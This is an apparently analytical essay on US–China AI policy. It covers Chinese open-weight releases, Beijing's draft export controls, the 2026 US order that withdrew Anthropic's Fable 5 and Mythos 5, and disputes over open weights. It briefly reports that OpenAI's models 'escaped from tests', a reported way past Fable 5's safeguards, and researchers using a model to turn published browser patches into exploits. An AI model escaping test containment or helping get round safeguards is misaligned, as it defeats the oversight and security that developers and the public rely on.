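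Anthropic's handling of its Mythos Preview model is the best evidence that a developer will use a lead for safety. Anthropic gave up general sales of the model while defenders searched for flaws in software, and says that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing delays American releases by about a month compared with Chinese ones.

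Firefox users benefited less than the number of repairs suggests. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used them to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Attackers with such a model can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, so defenders gain most from a lead if they finish delivering updates before the lead ends.

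Anthropic delayed access to Mythos Preview but kept building stronger models, releasing Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI stopped some training, but only after its models had escaped from tests. In these cases, developers used a lead to protect other people's software more readily than to slow their own research.

*2028* does not say how much of a 12- to 24-month lead American labs should use to proceed more cautiously. In its favourable scenario the lead keeps growing, which would be hard to achieve if the labs paused for long. A government that wants controls to improve safety could make that more likely by requiring developers to spend some of the lead time on testing and containment.

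### Whether a distant rival will bargain

Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States more leverage over China. A country far behind has less to lose from a limit on the most advanced models, and it may want access to chips or safety methods that only the leader can offer. But it may suspect that the limit is meant to keep it behind. Controls that deepen hostility could cancel the safety benefit of a longer lead, as in the 2013 race model.

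Recent evidence doesn't settle the point, because the measured lead has stayed well below 12 months. The leverage is also hard to use without giving some of it up. Offering China more chips in return for safety commitments would shrink the lead, but if Washington refuses ever to relax the controls, Beijing gains little by agreeing except protection from dangers it also fears.

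## Why Chinese developers release their weights and why Beijing may stop them

The best Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones, and most Chinese labs let anyone download their models. A developer that is behind gives up less by being open, and the Chinese government has encouraged openness for years. But since mid-2026, Beijing has been considering how much of its companies' best technology should leave the country.

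### What a developer behind the frontier gains

A developer that trails the frontier gives up less income when it publishes its weights, because customers who need the best model will not pay for the third best. In return, other people improve the model. USCC notes that Chinese labs build on one another's models without paying for pre-training again, and that smaller firms adapt them to narrow tasks. In late 2025, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a video-captioning model that ByteDance had made by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's models.

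*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 models that other people derived from such releases. On six tests of reasoning and knowledge, the best derived models repeatedly matched or beat the official ones, with the largest gains among small models. Some of that advantage is probably luck or tuning to the tests, since the best of hundreds of attempts will usually look good. Still, the original developer can study the successful derived models for free.

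Publishing a popular model also makes a young company known to investors and recruits. MiniMax, founded in 2021, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. A company that rents out computing power, such as Alibaba, can also earn money from people who run its free models on its servers.

China's chip shortage further reduces the sales a lab loses by releasing its weights. Suppose a lab has enough chips to serve 100,000 subscribers and 300,000 people want to subscribe. If releasing the weights sends half of them to other hosts, 150,000 remain, and the lab still sells everything it can supply. A lab with chips for all 300,000 would lose half its sales. Moonshot was closer to the first case in July 2026, when demand for Kimi K3 forced it to turn new subscribers away. The example ignores price competition from other hosts, which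 would reduce even the first lab's revenue. Still, it suggests that Chinese labs would have a stronger commercial reason to keep their models closed if they obtained many more chips.

### The state's reasons

The Chinese government supported open technology before the American chip controls. In the early 2000s the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, an open operating system meant to replace Microsoft Windows, and Huawei later contributed to OpenHarmony, an alternative to Google's Android. The national AI plan of 2017 encouraged open-source platforms, as did the five-year plan of 2021 and the "AI+" initiative of August 2025. With both Windows and Android, a foreign company controlled the leading product and China was trying to catch up, so this record doesn't show whether Beijing would still favour openness if Chinese labs took the lead. USCC leaves open whether the policy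 is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity.

Beijing also wants AI in factories, offices and public services, and free models that a firm can modify spread faster than expensive foreign ones. USCC argues that each factory that uses a model also generates data for training better ones. At one Guangdong factory, data from high-definition cameras helped AI improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Small models are enough for much of this work, so American limits on the most advanced chips hardly affect it.

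How much of an advantage this gives China is uncertain. The saving at the Guangdong factory is modest, and useful data does not automatically reach the companies that train models. Tang Jie of Z.ai wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered".

### Downloads and use

By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded to Hugging Face more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, more than from any Western model family. American companies now build on Chinese models, a reversal from when Chinese labs built on Meta's Llama. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots.

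The 100,000 figure overstates the number of separate uses, because such counts can include compressed copies and small add-ons. Totals for original models also depend on the counting method. The Chinese government had claimed 1,509 open releases by July 2025, while Epoch AI counted 337 Chinese open models by the end of that year.

USCC collected several measures of adoption, and they favour different countries:

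| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models published, running total | To the end of 2025 | 337 | 622 |
| Places among the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face | November to December 2025 | 7 | At most 3 |
| Share of visits to the websites of leading language models | August 2025 | About 7% | 93% |
| Visits to each country's most popular chatbot | December 2025 | 451 million | 5.7 billion |

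Chinese models are popular with software developers, while the public mostly visits American chatbots. Website visits don't count people who use a Chinese model inside another company's product, so the real difference in use is probably smaller than the last two rows imply. But the company that released the free model usually earns nothing from such a product.

Companies may also be hiding some of this use. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in scientific papers at broadly similar rates. But American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude and almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies' lawyers prefer not to disclose Chinese models. Alternatively, the companies may use Chinese models for research and choose others for products.

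### Whether American restrictions made China more open

If restrictions make foreign technology unreliable, developers should turn to models they can download and keep. Jin and colleagues tested this on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that programmers make to use or change it, in the five weeks before and after four American policy events. These were the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022, and the extensions of those controls in October 2023 and December 2024.

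Around these events, forks, or copies, of projects related to language models rose by 143 a week per 1,000 projects among developers whom the researchers classed as Chinese, and by 12 among those they classed as American. The difference was largest around the events that directly restricted chips. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power, relative to American researchers.

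The main weakness is how the study assigns developers to countries. It lacks data on where they live, so it counts every fork made before 18:00 as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study does too, its Chinese group covers 18 hours, including the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. A worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would then look three times as large in the Chinese group. That would not by itself explain a twelvefold difference, but the division is too crude to support a precise estimate.

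Other events may also have contributed. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024, within five weeks of the last policy change, and a popular release attracts forks regardless of American policy. The study also measures what programmers copied, not why companies published their models. Its evidence is consistent with American restrictions having raised Chinese demand for open models, but it cannot show that Alibaba or DeepSeek would have kept their weights private without the restrictions. Beijing was already promoting open source before the controls.

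### What it means for countries without frontier models

A government that rents a foreign model can lose access to it overnight, as users of Mythos did after Washington's order in June 2026. If it downloads the weights instead, it keeps a working model and depends on the developer only for the next version.

In Raschka's December comparison, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which gives a rough measure of that dependence. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, a country could keep using K3.1 Pro and wait about 84 days for an equally good American open-weight model, provided American developers kept up their pace. The delay might matter to a ministry that uses AI to defend its networks, but hardly to one that uses it to summarise documents. American developers might also publish less without Chinese competition.

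Even a cheap Chinese model carries other risks for a country that runs it. The model may avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, and USCC cites an American government finding that DeepSeek's open models were more exposed to cyber risks than comparable American ones. Hidden flaws are hard to rule out because nobody can read a model's weights as they would read a program. USCC is more concerned that if developers everywhere start from Chinese models, China will shape the design, data formats and security of AI systems far beyond its borders.

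Beijing also offers developing countries direct help with AI. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open-source development, and the government promised developing countries 5,000 training and study places over five years, according to HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation.

Researchers disagree about whether other countries can stay neutral between the two powers. Risse argues that they have to position themselves among the American, Chinese and European approaches. Munga describes the choice as a practical matter for African developers, which suggests that countries don't have to take sides. Open weights support Munga's view, because an office can run Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss on the same machine and switch when one improves.

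Staying neutral is harder with chips than with models. A country such as Brazil can use models from both the United States and China and still need Washington's permission for advanced chips. It can also choose between American and Chinese models only as long as both countries keep publishing them.

### The commercial reasons to stop

Once a developer publishes its weights, any hosting company can sell the same model without having paid to train it. Suppose training cost $50 million and the developer expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before the model becomes outdated. It has to recover 50 cents on every million tokens, a cost its rivals don't have. Moonshot charged about $1.20 per million tokens for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, when OpenAI charged $4.81 for GPT-5.2, a model with the same score on one independent index. A 50-cent disadvantage is serious at Moonshot's price, where it amounts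 to about 40% of what the customer pays.

A developer can avoid this by keeping its best model on its own servers. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed, as 荣 (2026) notes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. Moonshot compromises by selling access to a new model for a week or two before publishing the weights.

Chinese labs have not generally become less open. Jin and colleagues report that Z.ai and Moonshot have become more open over time, and Baidu itself has released the weights of some of its flagship models. The pressure to keep models closed is likely to grow as more of these companies go public and have to show a profit, particularly if one of them builds a model that customers cannot find an equal to elsewhere.

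### The talks of July 2026

In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce had met over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones.

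The officials had not made any decisions or set a timetable. According to TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, any limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters could not learn how they would work. The participants also discussed treating leaks or theft of private AI technology as a national security offence, and restricting who may invest in Chinese AI companies.

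A group of legal scholars who had met in May proposed the three-level system that some coverage linked to these talks. Their conclusions appeared in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, according to Quartz. Under the proposal, developers would only have to register ordinary open-source software, officials would review more capable tools for security, and the most powerful models would stay inside China or remain unreleased. Nobody has reported that the ministry adopted this plan.

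Security is one reason for Beijing's interest. Quartz reports that Chinese officials feared someone could use Anthropic's Mythos to break into Chinese systems. A Chinese model with similar skills, such as K3.1 Pro, poses the same kind of danger once anyone can download it. The consultancy Trivium China offers another explanation in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). It thinks Beijing has watched Washington work with American companies to control the release of dangerous models and wants a similar power.

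### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled technology exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence to export the other 26. The banned AI technologies would include software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code. AI methods for finding software flaws would need a licence.

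For large models, 荣 gives three thresholds, any one of which would make the core technology restricted:

- at least 10^26 calculations in training
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world

Training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a leading Chinese model of 2025, took about 1.5 × 10^25 calculations, according to USCC, which is less than a sixth of the first threshold. The size and rank criteria would cover more of the current models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 would qualify by size, with more than 2 trillion weights each. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but would qualify by rank because it is in the top ten.

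The rules would impose different requirements depending on how a model leaves China, as a ministry spokesperson explained in an interview published by the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The table combines the spokesperson's answers with details from 荣 and Global Times.

| How the technology would reach foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Export of models trained on China's most sensitive "core data", or of high-performance agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | Banned |
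| Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |
| Installing it on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publishing restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Offering a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers | Not covered |

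The draft is therefore much milder towards open weights than the July talks suggested. The exemption for public technology covers the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu kept closed. Foreign customers could also keep using closed Chinese models over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this would let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba continue expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of sensitive transfers.

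Under the draft, a developer would have to apply for a licence before publishing a new model. The ministry intends to grant these licences almost immediately, but Beijing could later stop granting them automatically if it decided to keep a particular model at home.

The controls are also a response to the attempted sale of Manus, an AI agent built by Chinese developers. The company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's planning agency blocked the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced it would remain independent. Under the draft, a company could not avoid the controls by changing its owner, because transferring control to a foreigner would count as an export.

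### The registration duty and the missing final list

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, Chinese exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. 央视新闻 explains that this covers sales of technology to foreign owners, licences for use abroad, changes of control and exports already under way. Exporters must decide for themselves whether the rule applies to them. An open-weight release arguably counts as a licence for use abroad, but the ministry's explanation does not settle this.

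The duty has not stopped releases. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the duty began. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it is the kind of model that the draft's size threshold describes.

Public consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries had not published a final list by early December 2026, so the thresholds and exemptions could still change.

### Safety rules that stop at the border

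Export controls determine which technology may leave China, while separate rules govern how AI behaves inside the country. According to Carnegie Endowment (2023), the most important early rules were a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, 2022 rules on synthetic images, sound and text, and 2023 draft rules on generative AI. The final generative AI rules make providers responsible for unlawful content and require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion.

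China has since added more specific rules. In April 2026, ten government bodies issued trial measures for ethics reviews of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. By July, China also had new rules on AI agents and on AI that imitates people. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, interprets these as a move from broad principles to detailed requirements. The amended Cybersecurity Law requires the state to strengthen risk prevention and security supervision in AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the law sets no detailed duties for companies and that the legislature has published no draft of a general AI law.

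Developers can also be liable for harm. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which the provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault. According to the court's commentary, the more autonomously a system acts, the more care its developer and provider must take.

The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers who offer none. They do not cover a bank in Brazil that downloads Qwen or a criminal who downloads K3. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was censored mainly in Chinese, which is consistent with the rules' domestic scope.

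The draft export controls would fill little of this gap. They ban the export of AI for writing malicious code, which reflects some concern about misuse. But the ministry has not said whether the ban would cover a general model that can also write such code, and its explanation does not make automatic licences depend on tests for dangerous abilities. If Beijing wanted to protect people abroad as well as its own technology, it could require developers to submit the results of such tests with each application to publish a model.

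## American policy on closed, open and Chinese models

The US government, like China's, encourages open-weight models while tightening control over its companies' strongest ones. It wants to keep the most capable models from rivals, limit the harm that models can do, and have other countries build on American AI. A measure that serves one aim often sets back another, as several decisions in the summer of 2026 did.

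### Support for open weights and exports

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, supports open weights partly for practical reasons, such as privacy and independence from suppliers. It also argues on strategic grounds that the United States should have leading open models "founded on American values", because open models could become global standards in business and research.

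Under the plan, developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. The government offers help, such as better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and sets no conditions on release. The plan also directs CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

In the same month President Trump created a programme to export American AI to allies in ready-made packages of infrastructure, tools and models. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), companies that join get faster export licence reviews, priority access to federal credit and government help winning foreign customers. Both policies spread American AI, but the packages tie customers more closely to American suppliers than open weights do.

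### Control, diffusion and leverage

Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, distinguished three strategies for sharing American AI with the world.

A strategy of control keeps advanced chips, large data centres and the weights of frontier models within a small group of close allies. Its supporters expect AI to transform military and economic power soon, so even a short lead could be decisive. They also worry about data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia, where the host government could steal the weights or seize the building. And a race among several countries at the frontier is harder to slow down than a race between two.

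A diffusion strategy aims to spread American AI as widely and quickly as possible. Changing systems is expensive, so the first supplier has an advantage, and customers the United States turns away may go to China. Supporters point to American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow. Britain's attempts to keep textile machinery at home during the Industrial Revolution mainly reduced British manufacturers' foreign sales.

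Under a strategy of leverage, the United States trades access to its technology for concessions. It might sell chips to a country that protects model weights properly, reports AI incidents or stops using Huawei's equipment. American officials must judge accurately how badly the other country needs the technology. The bargaining also takes time. Microsoft complained about the long wait for licences for its partnership with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

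Much of the disagreement between supporters of control and supporters of diffusion is about timing. If breakthroughs come suddenly, holding a rival back for months could matter a lot. If AI spreads through economies over decades, as electricity did, the countries that use it most widely will benefit most, and a short delay achieves little. Winter-Levy predicted that a stark demonstration of a new AI capability would make control more attractive, and Claude Mythos Preview provided one in April 2026.

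### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber skills. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public release. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an earlier version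 reportedly set the period at 90 days, until companies lobbied against it.

One clause states that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used other means to require licences for two models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The table shows who outside Anthropic could use these two models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over the following weeks.

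| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Trusted partners | Not yet released |
| After the order of 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| 26 June | Nobody | About 100 American organisations | About 20 companies |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The same group, with plans to add foreign partners | About 20 companies |

The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. David Sacks presented the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a company trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone make a working cyber weapon. He said the administration turned to export controls as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

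Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. According to the company, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argued that if one narrow method justified a withdrawal, no developer could release a new model.

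If Anthropic's description is right, the withdrawal prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 for the same work. Outsiders cannot check that description, because the government's letter gave no details of its security concern and neither side has published the full evidence.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public consultation. Washington had used such letters to block chip sales to China but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The rules applied most clearly to the export of weights, but a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers. The rules might also cover dangerous information in a model's answers, but they had not traditionally covered use over the internet, a gap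 the House had voted to close in January.

### What foreign users lost

The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, but the EU lost it within days. Chatham House notes that the ban also applied to cyber defenders in partner countries. It would have applied to Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, all of them American. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also allowed foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic to use it. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to actively look for and address security risks.

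Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, but the order may make foreign buyers wary of American models for much longer. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind the export programme no longer mattered to decision makers. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation and national security. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, thought that the order could be a one-off and that the programme was still worth joining.

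Chatham House argues that excluding allies also weakens security, because an AI-enabled financial crash or cyberattack would cross borders and governments would need shared evidence to respond. The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give selected countries access to the most capable models. This would be a form of leverage, but it would work only if partners trusted Washington to keep its commitments.

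### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly in late June, but the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked the company to start with a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied, and around 20 companies received access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

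In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent because it keeps good tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It described the model as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and as below the company's "critical" danger level. OpenAI accepted the delay as the quickest route to a wider release. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

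The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only. The government had just shut down a competitor's models, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. The think tank fears that an administration could use this power to favour one company over another, or secretly demand changes to models' answers about politics. It has no evidence that either has happened, but a company would find such abuse hard to prove without published standards or a right of appeal.

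Some of the critics still want the government to have a role. The think tank wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived a dispute over American companies' use of Chinese models, while the administration was still deciding how to treat closed American models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that officials had considered several ways to discourage such use in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation had stopped them all. Some of those colleagues had since left, and officials more worried about security had gained influence.

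| Option | How it would work | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American companies would in effect need a licence to deal with a listed Chinese lab | Dropped in 2025, threatened again in July 2026 |
| Security advisory | The NSA and a White House office would warn companies against Chinese models | Dropped in 2025 |
| Liability for hosts | American companies could host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and paid for any breach | Dropped in 2025 |
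| Supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department would restrict the models as a risk to domestic supply chains | Drafted and dropped in 2025 |
| Supply-chain-risk label | Companies that do business with the government would face limits on using the models | Discussed in July 2026 |

The last option comes from *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026), which reports that officials were also checking the models for censorship and hidden back doors. Any of these measures would affect law-abiding companies most, since criminals would ignore them. None would delete copies that people had already downloaded.

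Diplomacy was a further obstacle. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that an interagency panel had approved adding those companies to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

### The industry letter

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies signed a letter against restrictions on open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that OpenAI and Google joined after first abstaining, and that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

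According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safer, since they can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If everyone relies on a few closed systems, a fault in one can affect much of the economy. With open models, as with open-source software, many more people can look for weaknesses and build safeguards. The comparison with software is only partly convincing, because model weights are harder than source code to inspect and to correct after release. The companies also asked for targeted laws against misappropriation instead of broad limits on distillation, a technique every major lab uses.

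### Amodei's alternative

Amodei replied in late July that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. Banning Chinese models from American offices would not prevent that, since China might train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army. His second fear is misuse, and he noted that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

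Amodei proposed three other measures: denying China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks and apply equally to open and closed models. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thought Beijing might accept global tests, at least for biological weapons, because those weapons would endanger China too.

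Critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months these labs or their allies had approached the administration with ideas for a ban. Amodei accepted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his aim.

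Amodei's three measures would also help Anthropic. The first two would weaken its Chinese competitors, and the third would be harder for open-weight developers to satisfy, because testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. The letter's signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and also wants looser controls on selling them to China. Both sides' interests are a reason to examine the evidence closely, but they do not show which side is right about a given model. Mandatory tests by a public body would be easier to defend than tests designed by the leading labs, particularly if they exempted the less capable models of start-ups and universities, as Amodei suggested.

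CEPA considers a ban the only indefensible position and thinks the other two are fairly close. But they differ in an important way, because a mandatory test could lead a government to stop a release, while the signatories regard openness itself as a large part of the protection.

### Where the White House drew the line

In the week after K3's launch, the administration defended open weights and attacked how it believed Moonshot had trained the model. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Kratsios praised the use of distillation to make smaller, more efficient models and condemned covert copying on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies whose conduct amounted to theft.

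This distinction let the government threaten Chinese labs without restricting American developers of open models. But it does little for safety, because a model trained legally can be just as useful to a criminal as one trained on stolen answers.

### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models for government review on agreed security terms. The text reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

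The secrecy makes it hard to say how far this exemption goes. An American company may not know, for instance, whether the government expects to test a powerful open-weight model before its weights are released. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain the framework. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

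### The least review for the models hardest to recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. Other things being equal, a test before release is therefore worth more for an open model. Suppose a hosted model and an open model each have a dangerous fault that people discover a month after release. The hosted model's developer withdraws it, so the harm lasts one month, but copies of the open model stay in use until something better replaces them, perhaps a year after release. If both models cause the same harm each month, a test that catches the fault prevents 12 times as much harm in the open model. Testing the open model would be as worthwhile as testing the hosted one even if the open model were only a twelfth as likely to have the fault. The framework nevertheless concentrates on closed models.

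Several reasons support this choice. The best closed models are usually ahead, so new dangers tend to appear in them first. In July, K3 was well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. A voluntary scheme also depends on companies wanting a good relationship with the US government, which Chinese labs have little reason to seek. Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Reviewing only American open models would burden the developers the Action Plan was meant to encourage.

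The law is another obstacle, because American export rules generally do not cover technology that is already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings have left the federal government limited room to regulate open-weight models. Courts have not settled whether model weights are a form of speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

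Politics probably mattered as well. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

These reasons explain why the framework cannot cover Moonshot. They are weaker grounds for excluding a capable American open-weight model, since testing before publication would be voluntary. The argument that open models trail the frontier also holds only temporarily. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in Britain's simulated attacks, and anyone could download it from 4 November, less than five months after Washington cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5.

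The government can also learn about Chinese models outside the framework by testing them, as CAISI did with K3. Such tests cannot stop a release, but they can show American hospitals and banks what to prepare for.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's conflict with Anthropic began before Mythos, over how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that the Pentagon ended an agreement with the company and, in March 2026, declared it a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before.

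The Pentagon has a serious argument, because elected officials and the courts, rather than a supplier, normally decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. A commander also needs to know that a system will not refuse an order or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic could reply that a company may choose what it sells, and that the government was free to buy from someone else. The label goes further than ending a contract, because it marks the company as a threat.

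The government's conduct is hard to reconcile with the label. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Because of the dispute, some observers thought the June export order looked like retaliation, especially after Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

Courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October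 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning matters for the choice between open and closed models. A developer protects against misuse mainly through its power to monitor, change and withdraw a hosted model, but a military customer may see that power as a weakness. An army would avoid it by running downloaded weights. State demand for reliable military capability could therefore become another reason to favour open weights, or closed models that the developer hands over without conditions.

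Other developers have an incentive to accept such terms, because those that insist on limits on government use now risk losing the contract and their standing with the officials who review their next model. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

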